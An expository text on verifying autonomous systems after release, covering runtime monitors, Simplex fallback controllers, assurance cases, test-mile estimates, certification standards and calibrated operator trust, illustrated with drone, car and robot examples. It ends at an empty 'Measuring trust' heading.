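The proof that every drone alert appears in time assumes that position reports arrive every tenth of a second, that alerts don't arise too often, and that the drones run the program the engineers verified. These conditions can change after release. The operator may fly in gustier weather than the engineers expected, a worn receiver may deliver half as many reports, or an update may replace the code that detects collision courses. After any of these changes, the proof may no longer apply to the drones.

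Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, trace part of the problem to current approaches to certification, which often assume that engineers can list every hazard beforehand and that the list will not change during the system's life. They propose that the system itself should check whether it is still within the bounds under which a regulator certified it. To do this, it needs a description of those bounds and of how each of its parts should behave. If a sensor that should send 20 updates a second sends only 10, the software can detect the fault by counting. It is harder to detect a sensor that has lost its calibration and sends wrong values at the right rate.

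### From a formula to a monitor

A runtime monitor can use the same formula as a model checker, but it checks only one run, and only the part that has happened so far. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, analyse what a monitor can conclude from that part. Let *t* be the states so far and *u* an infinite continuation:

```
True:      tu satisfies the formula for every u
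False:     tu satisfies the formula for no u
Unknown:   otherwise
```

"The drone eventually lands" becomes true when the drone lands, but no finite run can make it false. The reverse holds for "the drones never collide": it becomes false at the first collision, but no finite run can make it true. If the collision requirement had no deadline, no finite run could make it true or false, so a monitor for it would be useless.

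With the half-second deadline, the monitor can reach a verdict on each collision course in time. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) defines a formula's horizon as the period the formula refers to. Once that period has passed, the monitor has all the data it needs. But the collision requirement as a whole begins with "always", which gives it an infinite horizon, so the verdict on it can only be false or unknown.

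One way to build the monitor is formula progression, in which the software replaces the formula after each state with whatever remains to be checked. With ten ticks per second, a missed alert looks like this:

```
Tick 0, collision course, no alert:   F≤4 alert, and the original formula
Tick 1, no alert:                     F≤3 alert, and the original formula
...
Tick 4, no alert:                     F≤0 alert, and the original formula
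Tick 5, no alert:                     false
```

While two drones stay on a collision course, every tick adds another deadline. The monitor can drop all but the oldest, which is the strictest, so it needs only one counter for each pair of drones.

Amjad and colleagues proved that progression gives the three verdicts defined above, provided that the software can simplify formulas well enough. This condition matters for a formula such as "an alert eventually appears, or there is eventually a moment without one", which every run satisfies. The verdict on each half is unknown at the start, so a monitor that only combined the two verdicts would report "unknown" for the whole formula instead of "true".

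Engineers can also translate the formula into a finite-state monitor before release. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends this method to systems whose parts run at the same time, where the order of independent events may be unclear. The monitor gives the same verdict for every possible order, but in the worst case its size grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

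### A monitor for the alert assumption

Engineers should also monitor the assumption behind the shared display, that each kind of alert arises at most once in any 2 seconds. For an alert of kind *k*, the formula is:

```
G ( arises(k) → not P[1:19] arises(k) )
```

Here P[*a*:*b*] *p* means that *p* was true at some moment between *a* and *b* ticks ago. The formula therefore requires at least 20 ticks, or 2 seconds, between alerts of the same kind.

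The monitor could store the last 19 ticks and search them each time. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) instead marks the future moments that an event affects. Here, each alert marks the ticks at which another alert of its kind would come too soon, and one number per kind is enough:

```
at the start:   blocked_until[k] := −1   for each kind k

when an alert of kind k arises at tick t:
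    if t ≤ blocked_until[k]:   report a violation
    blocked_until[k] := t + 19
```

Other timed formulas can need more memory. The monitors in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) store sets of time intervals that vary in size.

In the earlier example with gusty wind, this monitor would report a violation at 0.3 seconds, when the second collision course arises. A monitor for the no-target requirement could report nothing until the deadline passed at 1.1 seconds, so monitoring the assumption gives the software an extra 0.8 seconds to respond. But it produces unnecessary warnings when both drones have targets, because the display can then easily handle two collision alerts 0.3 seconds apart.

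A monitor is also a program and can have bugs. NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers with a tool called Copilot, which compiles a short specification into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that tries to prove, for each monitor, that the C code triggers the same warnings as the specification on every input. The team built it from existing tools in just under a year. It exposed several bugs in Copilot, including one that gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

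### Responding to a violation

The system may still have time to act when a monitor detects a failed assumption, whereas the harm may already be done by the time a requirement fails. Fisher and colleagues suggest that software with a faulty sensor could notify the operator, change the mission, or ignore the sensor and rely on other sensors. Another warning on the drone display would make the problem worse, so the software could instead merge repeated collision alerts, if someone has approved that behaviour in advance.

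The response can also come in stages. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down if radiation exceeds one threshold. If radiation exceeds a higher one, the robot stops and waits for people to retrieve it. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a robot on the ground, but a drone that stops its motors will fall, so it needs a second controller that can fly it.

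### Switching to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture provides such a fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its main parts: a complex controller that engineers may be unable to verify fully, a verified safety controller, and a verified decision module that switches between the two controllers. The braking car's filter is a simple example, in which the safety controller applies the brakes.

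The safety controller cannot prevent a crash if a drone is already flying too fast towards a nearby wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines a set of recoverable states. Every state in the set satisfies the safety limits, and the safety controller can keep a system that starts in the set from leaving it. The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while the system is still in a recoverable state, so it has to predict when the system is about to leave the set.

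How far it must look depends on timing. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, present a framework for programming robots in which the decision module runs every Δ seconds and applies this rule:

```
if the system could leave the recoverable states within 2Δ:   use the safety controller
otherwise:                                                     let the complex controller continue
```

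One Δ may pass before the next check, and another before the safety controller's first command takes effect. In one example, Δ is 150 milliseconds, so the module checks 300 milliseconds ahead.

Suppose the braking car checks its gap every quarter of a second, and switching to braking can take another quarter of a second. Its reaction time can then reach half a second, so at 15 m/s it may continue only if the gap exceeds 29.1 metres. An engineer who forgot the switching delay would calculate 23.8 metres. A car that passed this faulty check at 24 metres could accelerate for half a second, brake, and still hit the obstacle at almost 8 m/s (28 km/h).

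Finding the recoverable states is often the hardest part. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some designs calculate switching conditions in advance, while others check the complex controller's commands during operation and use a stored safe plan if a check takes too long. If engineers underestimate the set of recoverable states, the system remains safe but switches more often than necessary.

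The decision module also needs a rule for switching back to the complex controller. SOTER switches back only in a smaller, safer set of states. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a minimum waiting time so that the system can stabilise first.

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER in simulation and on a real drone. A widely used flight controller running without SOTER overshot its waypoints at high speed and flew paths that hit obstacles. The drone stayed safe under SOTER even when the researchers put bugs into the complex controller. But they assumed that there was no wind, that all obstacles were stationary and known, and that the drone's estimates of its own position were accurate within fixed bounds.

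The guarantee also depends on the safety controller and decision module running in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash either of them. *S3A* (2012) describes a design that puts both on a separate chip to avoid sharing a processor.

### Monitoring Autoware

Monitors can also connect a proof to software that is too complicated to verify directly. Ishii did this for the self-driving system Autoware, using the simplified model described earlier.

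The safety property in that study requires the car to stay within a narrow band around the arc to its next waypoint, and to have a speed in the target range when it is close enough to the waypoint. The progress property is that if the car is moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of accelerations will take it there at the right speed. Neither property covers other vehicles or pedestrians, and Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work.

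Ishii gave Autoware 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using two simulators. A script divided the recordings into overlapping stretches and checked whether the car met the model's conditions at the start and at every later step. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the stretches fell into these groups:

| Result | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met at the start | 9.4% | 11.2% |
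| All conditions met, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions met, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Condition broken later, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Condition broken later, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The monitor never failed to flag a missed waypoint at any tolerance that Ishii tried. Its warnings were also informative. When the car started correctly but later violated a condition, it missed the waypoint in about 84% of cases in the simple simulator and 90% in the detailed one.

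The results depended heavily on the position tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05 metres, the share of stretches in which the car met every condition and reached the waypoint fell to 63.9% and 43.7%. The monitor also exposed unexpected accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s² in the recordings, although the controller's settings limited acceleration to 1 m/s² and the model allowed 1.5 m/s².

The percentages exclude seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one, because planning or control failures left no recording. They therefore make Autoware look somewhat more reliable than it was.

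Ishii ran the monitor on recordings after the drives and did not measure its overhead, but judged it light enough to run during a drive. Control steps in these tests lasted at most 0.03 seconds, so a live monitor would have to keep up with them. The car would also need a fallback for violations, which Ishii did not build.

### The debris-removal robot

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) combines proofs and monitors for a robot that grips a spent rocket motor by its nozzle and pulls it closer. The team began to verify the software when it was almost complete. They wrote two main requirements, to grasp the target and to avoid colliding with it, and divided these into 18 more detailed ones.

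The team used the program verifier Dafny to check requirements on the software that filters the camera's three-dimensional image and chooses where to grip. They proved, for instance, that the filtered image is never empty and that the software sets a warning flag if it finds no possible grip. These proofs cover a Dafny translation of the robot's Python program. Dafny lacked some of Python's library functions, so the team wrote simplified versions. One returns the unfiltered image if the filter would otherwise remove every point. The proof that the filtered image is never empty therefore applies to the robot only if its Python program also does this.

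One of the formal requirements was also too weak. The English version called for "several candidate grasping points", but the formula required only that the number of candidates be at least zero, which is true even if the software finds none.

The team built monitors for eight requirements and ran them on log files. These monitors split the verdict "unknown" into "satisfied so far" and "violated so far". When the gripper closes, for example, the verdict becomes "violated so far" until a message confirms that the gripper is near the chosen point. If the run ends before that message arrives, the violation becomes final.

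The robot met its requirements in simulation, but two monitors reported violations on the physical test bed:

| Requirement | Original value | Problem on the test bed | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling distance | 0.3 to 0.5 m | The arm's safety mode stopped it sooner | 0.2 to 0.5 m |
| Gripping force | 180 N | This was the gripper's maximum, and it could not always reach it | 100 to 180 N |

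The team based the new values on experiments and similar cases. This is reasonable if the old values were poor estimates, but someone should still check that a 0.2-metre pull and a 100-newton grip are enough for the mission. Without that check, engineers could stop any monitor from reporting violations by relaxing its requirement.

To test the monitors, Farrell and colleagues reduced the gripping force to 40 newtons, and the target slipped out during the pull. The monitors for force and pulling distance both detected the fault, about 134 seconds after the robot first registered the grasp. The log recorded the loss of the target right after the low force reading, so a live monitor might have had too little time to prevent the loss. They injected only this fault, so the test does not show how many other faults the monitors would catch.

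Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One was that the target must be motionless before contact, which was true in the tests because the team never set the target moving. In orbit, this would be an assumption about the environment, and Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed robot would need a way to check it.

### What to prove again after an update

If engineers change the code, they have to show again that the program matches the model, even if the model stays the same. If they change a requirement, they have to check the model against the new formula. New brakes or a new radio may change the numbers in the environment assumptions, which affects both the proofs and the monitors. A new version of a verification tool can create work too. Earlier proofs about Ishii's model used commands that the theorem prover no longer offered, so Ishii had to prove both properties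 from scratch.

Engineers can limit this work by giving each component a contract in the assumption/guarantee form. For the collision alert, they might use these two:

```
Detector:  if position reports arrive every 0.1 s,
           it requests an alert within 0.1 s of the start of a collision course

Display:   if at most one collision alert is waiting at a time,
           it shows each alert within 0.4 s of the request
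```

Together, the contracts guarantee an alert within half a second. If engineers replace the detector, they only have to prove that the new one meets its contract, and the proof for the display still holds. If the new detector takes 0.15 seconds, the total could reach 0.55 seconds. The engineers then have to make the display faster or reconsider the requirement.

The contracts must cover everything that one component can do to another. A new detector might be as fast as the old one but repeatedly lose and rediscover the same collision course. It would then request an alert each time, breaking the display's assumption about how often requests arrive. The detector's contract therefore needs a limit on repeated requests. If both components share a processor, engineers also have to check that the new detector leaves enough time for the display.

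*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines contracts with verified fallback controllers. This can make some updates much easier. *S3A* notes that engineers can upgrade the complex controller safely as long as the safety controller and decision module remain correct, though they still need to test whether the upgraded system performs its task.

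The debris-removal team also benefited from separate components. They split image filtering from grip selection in both the Python program and the Dafny model, and the proofs needed only modest changes. Farrell and colleagues consider modularity the main factor in whether their approach could scale to more complex systems.

### Continuous assurance

Even with modular proofs, someone has to notice when a change calls for new evidence. To help with this, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose adding labels to the assurance case, which they draw as a diagram of claims and evidence. The labels on each claim would list the monitors for its assumptions and the estimated cost of renewing its evidence.

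During operation, a claim would reopen if a monitor detected a violated assumption or if a confidence score fell below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update, an impact analysis would classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers would then decide which evidence to renew first, based on the effort required and the importance for safety. Tools could rerun the checks that take less effort, while people reviewed the more complex or critical claims.

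The team demonstrated only the pre-release part of this process, using models of the nuclear inspection robot. Their plugin reruns the probabilistic model checker PRISM whenever an engineer saves the properties file, then regenerates the matching part of the assurance case. This helps prevent the assurance case from citing an old proof. But engineers have to link the results from the team's other model checker and add the labels by hand. Changing only the robot's PRISM model apparently does not trigger a new check.

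Automatic checks can also repeat a mistake in a formula. The paper describes one property as a guarantee that critical radiation always puts the robot into emergency mode. In simplified notation, its formula is:

```
P≥1 [ F ( radiation = critical  and  mode = emergency ) ]
```

This requires the robot to encounter critical radiation on every mission, with probability 1. In the model, the chance is only about 2% per move, and a mission has at most four moves. The formula is therefore false even if the robot always reacts correctly. A formula that matches the description would be:

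```
P≥1 [ G ( radiation = critical  →  F mode = emergency ) ]
```

Until someone corrects the formula, the plugin will check the wrong property after every update.

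## Arguing to a certifier that the requirements are met

A certifier must decide whether the drones may fly, and a proof that every drone alert appears within half a second supports only part of that decision. An assurance case sets out the rest of the argument, with the evidence for each part.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

Engineers often draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from 1998. Yan and colleagues list its six main elements. Goals are the claims. Strategies describe how a claim divides into subclaims. The division continues until each subclaim can be supported directly by evidence, which GSN calls a solution. Context fixes the meaning and limits of a claim, such as the software version it covers. Justifications give the reasons a step is acceptable. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on but does not support.

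The assumptions in a safety argument deserve the closest reading. In a well-known GSN example, the argument that a control system is acceptably safe rests partly on the claim that engineers have dealt with every identified hazard. The example lists "All hazards have been identified" as an assumption, although this may be the hardest part of the argument to establish.

A small case for the drones could have this top claim: the operator gets an alert in time whenever two drones are on a collision course. Its context would be one version of the software, one type of radio and a fleet of up to ten drones. Four subclaims support it, and only one of them rests on a proof:

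| Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula captures what operators need | Operators' verdicts on sample runs | At top speed, half a second is too late |
| Every run of the model satisfies the formula | A machine-checked proof | Someone changed the model after the proof |
| The program does only what the model allows | Tests generated from the model, run on the drone's processor | No test includes the last drone on the list |
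| The proof's assumptions hold in flight | Radio measurements and a runtime monitor | Reports arrive late near a radio mast |

Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. It is more useful than general unease because someone can investigate it. Heitmeyer's team built a similar chain for the Navy's communications device, from a precise model to a demonstration about the code.

Ladkin lists many defeaters in *The Use of Formal Methods*. If a company asks a summer intern to prove that a design meets its requirements, the intern may misstate the requirements or misunderstand the theorem prover's output. The requirements may leave out a critical situation, or the developers may change the design after the proof. The code generator, compiler or processor may be faulty. Ladkin concludes that a company cannot assure the quality of its software just by claiming to have used formal methods.

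### What a proof saves in test miles

A certifier could ask for test results instead of a proof. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how much driving that would take. If a car has a fatal failure with probability *r* on each mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the car has to drive far enough without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%:

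```
(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)  ≈  3/r
```

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that autonomous cars match that rate would take about 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing around 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

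*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies made their estimates with the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above, and it matters little for the figure of 8.8 billion miles, because the normal distribution works well with 96 deaths.

Road evidence about injuries accumulates much faster. By the same formula, showing a rate below the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, it reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%. This is the company's own comparison, but the numbers are large enough to be informative. They come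 from cars already in service, though, so they could not have helped a certifier decide whether to allow the first ones.

A proof can reduce the test miles by changing what engineers have to count. The braking car from earlier never hits a stationary obstacle as long as its brakes and its measurement of the gap stay within stated limits. Before it can hit one, an assumption has to fail. For deaths of this kind:

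```
death rate = rate of failed assumptions × chance that a failed assumption causes a death
```

Suppose one failed assumption in 1,000 causes a death. The engineers then have to show that assumptions fail less than 1.09 times per 100,000 miles. This takes about 275,000 miles without a failed assumption, which the same 100 cars could drive in under five days.

The saving depends on the figure of one in 1,000, which needs its own evidence. The engineers also have to detect every failed assumption. A car cannot log a pedestrian that its cameras missed, so the engineers would need a second set of sensors or people to review the recordings. The proof also does not cover a truck hitting the car from behind after the car has braked correctly.

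A proof can replace the miles that engineers would drive to look for mistakes in the braking logic, but they still have to measure the brakes, the sensors and the behaviour of other drivers. After a software update, a tool may be able to repeat the proof overnight, whereas miles driven with the old software may no longer count.

### The inspection rover

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues built an assurance case around several kinds of proof. They designed a rover for the purpose, which drives around an indoor square grid, visits places hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges its battery. They identified 25 hazards and wrote 28 requirements. They used the model checker Kind 2, which can derive a property of the whole system from the contracts of its components, and Event-B, a modelling language with tools for theorem proving.

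| Claim | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rover never runs out of battery | Kind 2 | Proved in under 20 seconds |
| It visits every reachable hot spot | Kind 2 | Proved on a 3×3 grid in minutes and on a 4×4 grid in hours; larger grids did not finish after several days |
| It never hits an obstacle | Kind 2 | Not proved, because the vision component had no model |
| Its planned routes never contain a known obstacle | Event-B | Proved, without Kind 2's problem with larger grids |
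| It knows its own position | Physical tests needed | Not proved |

No single tool could have produced all these results, but the proof about routes does not make up for the missing proof about collisions. The rover can still hit an obstacle if its vision component misses the obstacle or if its software is wrong about where the rover is. An honest assurance case has to show the collision claim as unfinished, and Bourbouh and colleagues call theirs an interim version.

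They divided the argument about the battery proof into four subclaims:

- The formal requirement has the same meaning as the English one.
- The verification tool gives trustworthy results.
- The different models all describe the same design.
- The result itself is valid, given what it assumes about other components.

People had to support part of this argument by hand. For instance, they compared the design in the assurance tool with the versions in Simulink, Kind 2 and Event-B, because no program could do it.

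The fourth subclaim can mislead because the team's software turns any requirement that mentions only a component's inputs into an assumption. It did this to the rule that the rover must choose the charger as its destination when the battery is too low. A proof that assumes this rule cannot show that the rover obeys it, so another proof is needed. The team did separately verify the component that chooses destinations.

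The work took four specialists, who had to work closely together to identify each tool's assumptions. They describe much of the integration as ad hoc. They also changed the design to suit the tools, for example by numbering the grid's cells instead of using coordinates. Such changes are reasonable in a new design but may be impossible in a finished product.

### Evidence from RoboChart models

In February 2026, Yan and colleagues automated much of the process of getting from a requirement to its evidence for robots modelled in RoboChart. An engineer first rewrites the requirement using a template such as "When A occurs, B shall also be seen". Software turns the rewritten requirement into a formal property, which the engineer checks with a suitable tool. Other software then adds the outcome to the assurance case and removes the old evidence. If a check fails, the case records the failure and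 shows that the claim is no longer supported. The engineer still has to open the verification tool to see a counterexample.

The team tried this with 12 properties of four robots. Having several tools helped. For example, the model checker FDR could not handle the real-valued parameters in an underwater vehicle's safety monitor, so the team used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that the monitor never gets stuck.

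The new software took less than 0.7 seconds per robot, excluding the verification itself. Filling in a template took 5 to 10 minutes per requirement. The team estimates that this saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing the property by hand and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the case. The first verification therefore takes about as long with the template as without it, and the time savings come later, when the model changes but the requirements stay the same.

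Automation can also fill a case with evidence that is correct but too weak. One of the robots delivers mail between eight offices. The top claim is that it delivers the mail, and the danger is a flat battery. Three requirements support the claim:

- The probability of running out of power is below 0.5 at each office.
- The robot makes more than eight moves on average before it runs out.
- There is at least one run in which it never gets stuck.

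The tool PRISM confirmed the first requirement for all eight offices. But a robot with a 12% chance of running out of power at each office could satisfy all three requirements, and the finished diagram would show evidence under every claim, even though the robot would be stranded 96% of the time.

The painting robot uses high voltage, which can start a fire, so its software has to set the voltage to zero when the power supply fails. The generated check compares the sequences of events that the software can produce with those that the requirement allows. It rules out any other event between the power failure and the response. But software that froze right after the power failure would produce no forbidden event, so it would pass without setting the voltage to zero. The assurance case therefore also needs a proof that the software does not freeze.

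### Adding up unequal evidence

Proofs, tests and reviews justify different degrees of confidence, and there is no generally accepted way to combine them. *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (2019) describes linking different kinds of results as difficult. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives each part of an inspection robot a formal contract and lets engineers check that contract by whatever method suits the part, deliberately keeping the link between contract and check informal.

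The contract for the part that estimates the robot's position required it to output exactly one position. The team reviewed the code to check that sensor noise did not change the estimate while the robot stood still. Code that consistently gave the wrong position could pass that review, so the review does not support a later proof that assumes an accurate position.

Engineers could give every claim a probability. If each of the four subclaims in the drone case has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. Making the proof perfect would reduce this only to 15%, so the engineers should spend their next month on one of the other three subclaims.

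However, the 5% figures are hard to justify. A code review has no standard error rate. A test result with 95% confidence does not mean the claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that also depends on what the engineers knew beforehand. The claims may also fail together. If engineers generate both the proof and the tests from the same wrong formula, the two will agree, and a certifier may mistake the agreement for independent support.

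*IDDMBSE* counts a design as assured only if it passes the formal, statistical and runtime checks, rather than giving it a total score. This seems better than averaging the results, since a strong proof should not make up for a failed test. But all three checks use the same model of the requirements, so a mistake in that model can affect all three. A certifier would learn more from the weakest claim and its evidence than from any combined score.

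### Should the argument itself be formal?

Some researchers want to write the whole assurance argument in formal logic, including the steps that connect the evidence to the top claim. In 2015 the safety researcher Patrick Graydon asked whether this solves a real problem. Graydon argued that engineers can sometimes prove that code matches a specification, but that it isn't clear that formalising an assurance argument improves it enough to justify the effort. Formalising the argument may also exclude readers who don't know formal logic, and they may be the most likely to notice a missing hazard.

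On the other side, *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019) describes a system that checks the structure of an assurance case by machine and lets engineers combine formal and informal material. It also cites John Rushby's work on using formal logic to avoid fallacies in assurance arguments. A machine can reliably find a circular argument or a claim without evidence, and repeat the check after every change.

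That reply shows what the tools can do, but not that certifiers make better decisions with them. An experiment could settle much of this by giving assessors the same case in both forms, with planted errors, and counting how many they find. Until then, it seems sensible to let software check the structure and to keep the argument in words that a drone operator can read. The mail robot's case would pass a structural check, but a person who asked how often the robot gets stranded would find the gap.

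### A framework for certifying autonomy

Some of the missing claims should come from regulators. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that when software takes over from a trained human, someone has to specify the professional behaviour that current rules take for granted. They divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers:

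- The reactions layer responds directly to the surroundings, as an autopilot does when it holds a course.
- The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as the Rules of the Air.
- The principles layer handles unusual situations in which the system may have to break a rule.

Suppose a failing drone can either crash in a populated area or reach an unpopulated one by crossing a geofence, a virtual boundary it must normally respect. The rules layer would keep it inside the boundary, but the principles layer should let it cross and inform air traffic control. Engineers could verify this ranking the same way as the one for the crashing aircraft described earlier. They would also need simulation and physical tests for the reactions layer.

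Fisher and colleagues want regulators to state the rules a system must obey, the overall behaviour they expect, and the things it must never do, including those too obvious to mention to a human. Regulators should also specify how busy the system will be, so that air traffic control software cannot meet its safety rules by grounding every aircraft.

They suggest looking for further requirements in the way authorities license people. Examiners test some driving or flying skills directly but assume others. For example, they do not check that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, or notices when an aircraft starts to vibrate oddly. Some tests are also poorly suited to software. A program could store the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them, so assessors would have to test it in realistic scenarios or prove that it applies the rules.

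The framework comes with case studies from seven fields, but it is a roadmap that developers cannot yet use to submit a system for certification. Its best feature is that it requires different evidence for different decisions, so a proof about the Rules of the Air would no longer have to substitute for evidence about steering or ethics.

### Aviation and road rules in 2026

Civil aviation has the clearest rules for formal evidence. Compliance with the standard DO-178C is the main way to get aircraft software approved. Its formal methods supplement, DO-333, adapts the standard's objectives so that a proof can count in place of some reviews or tests. Developers must justify the assumptions behind each analysis.

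Learned components fit these rules badly because DO-178C calls for tracing requirements to code, and nobody writes a neural network's parameters to meet a particular requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) analysed why developers could not reliably use existing aviation standards for AI. SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE are developing a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

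The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. This first proposal would not cover a drone that makes its own decisions without a human partner. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

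The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 grew out of the industrial standard IEC 61508, which recommends formal methods for all but its lowest level of safety requirement. ISO 26262 requires a safety case, meaning an assurance case about safety, and addresses hazards from faulty electronics and software. But a neural network can miss a pedestrian even when it runs exactly as its developers built it. Two later documents deal with this problem. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in vehicles. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres on the safety case and leaves the choice of methods to developers, who can offer a proof as evidence but do not have to.

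### Questions for a verification report

Ladkin lists 26 tasks for which mature formal methods exist, from analysing requirements to calculating how long a program can take to run. An assessor can ask of each one whether the developers did it. Ladkin adds that a completed list is not enough, because developers also have to do the tasks well and connect them into an unbroken chain from the safety requirements to the code on the processor. These questions should reveal most of the breaks in that chain:

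1. What exactly did the tool prove? The report should print the formula next to the English requirement and give an example of a run that the formula forbids.
2. Did the developers rule out an empty proof, by checking that the trigger occurs in the model and by planting faults?
3. Which versions of the model, program and compiler does the result cover, and are they the ones on the vehicle?
4. What connects the model to the machine code? Each translation needs its own evidence, and so does the absence of errors such as division by zero.
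5. What does the proof assume, and does a measurement, another proof or a monitor support each assumption? What will the vehicle do if one of them fails?
6. What did the tools fail to prove? The report should include checks that ran out of time, and limits such as the rover's 4×4 grid.
7. Which tools does the result depend on, and has an independent program checked the proof?
8. Could every subclaim be true and the top claim still be false, as with the mail robot?
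9. Who tried to defeat the case, what did they find, and which of their doubts remain open?

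## Whether proof leads people to trust the system, and rightly

Suppose engineers have proved that the drone software displays every collision alert within half a second, and the proof's assumptions hold. The software may now deserve more trust, operators who hear about the proof may trust the software more, and their trust may become better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matches what the software can do. Each of these can happen without the others. If the engineers fix three bugs to complete the proof but tell nobody, the software is more trustworthy but the operators' trust stays the same. If a salesman mentions the proof and the operators stop looking out for helicopters, which the model never included, they trust the software more but their trust is less well calibrated.

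A defence analyst quoted in *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024) noted that you can say "you don't trust something, but you could acknowledge it is trustworthy".

There is good evidence that verification can make a system more trustworthy. It exposed a dangerous fault in the Navy's weapons panel and a fuel error that simulated flights of an unmanned aircraft had missed. A proof that succeeds at the first attempt leaves the program unchanged, so it adds evidence without making the system safer. How proofs affect people is much less well established.

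### Overtrust and undertrust

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system can do, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) surveys ways to influence people's trust in autonomous systems. It uses two older terms for the behaviour that overtrust and undertrust produce. Misuse is relying on a system too much, and disuse is relying on it too little, for instance by switching it off too soon.

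Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan underused automatic landing functions, apparently an example of disuse. In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) give a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot as an example of overtrust. They blame the driver's over-reliance, but the news report they cite covers only the opening of an investigation.

Whether someone should rely on a system depends on the stakes as well as its reliability. Let *p* be the probability that a collision alert appears in time, *L* the harm if it does not and nobody is watching, and *k* the cost of having the operator watch the map. Relying on the alert makes sense if:

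```
(1 − p) × L  <  k
```

The operator doesn't know *p* and acts on an estimate, and a small error in that estimate can do more harm than a large one. Suppose the harm outweighs the effort of watching by 1,000 to 1, so the operator should rely on the alert only if it works more than 99.9% of the time. Suppose also that it actually works 99.5% of the time. An operator who believes the figure is 99.99% will wrongly stop watching, while one who believes it is 95% will rightly keep watching, despite being further from the truth.

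A single figure also hides the conditions under which a system works. In another constructed example, the drones get into 1,000 collision courses. The radio link works during 950 of them, and every alert then appears in time, as the engineers proved. The link is faulty during the other 50, and 20 of those alerts come late. A green light shows when the link works. The table compares four operators, assuming that an operator who watches the map always notices the danger:

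| Operator | Collision courses watched | Late alerts that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the alert | 0 | 20 |
| Never relies on it | 1,000 | 0 |
| Relies on it 98% of the time, at random | 20 | about 20 |
| Relies on it when the light is green | 50 | 0 |

The alert works 98% of the time overall, so the third operator's reliance matches the average exactly but does almost no good. The fourth operator has calibrated trust. A proof can help people calibrate their trust in a way that an average from tests cannot, because a proof comes with the conditions under which it holds. But someone has to tell the operator those conditions, and the operator has to be able to see whether they hold.

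### Measuring trust

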